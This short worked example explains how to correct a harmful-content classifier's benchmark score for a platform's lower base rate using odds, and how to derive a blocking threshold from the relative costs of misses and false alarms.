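Suppose half of the benchmark's texts are harmful but only 1% of a platform's messages are. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Dividing these odds by 99 to correct for the platform's lower rate of harmful messages gives about 0.09, or a probability of 8%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the moderator should block messages whose true probability of being harmful is above 0.1, which corresponds to a benchmark score above 0.917.
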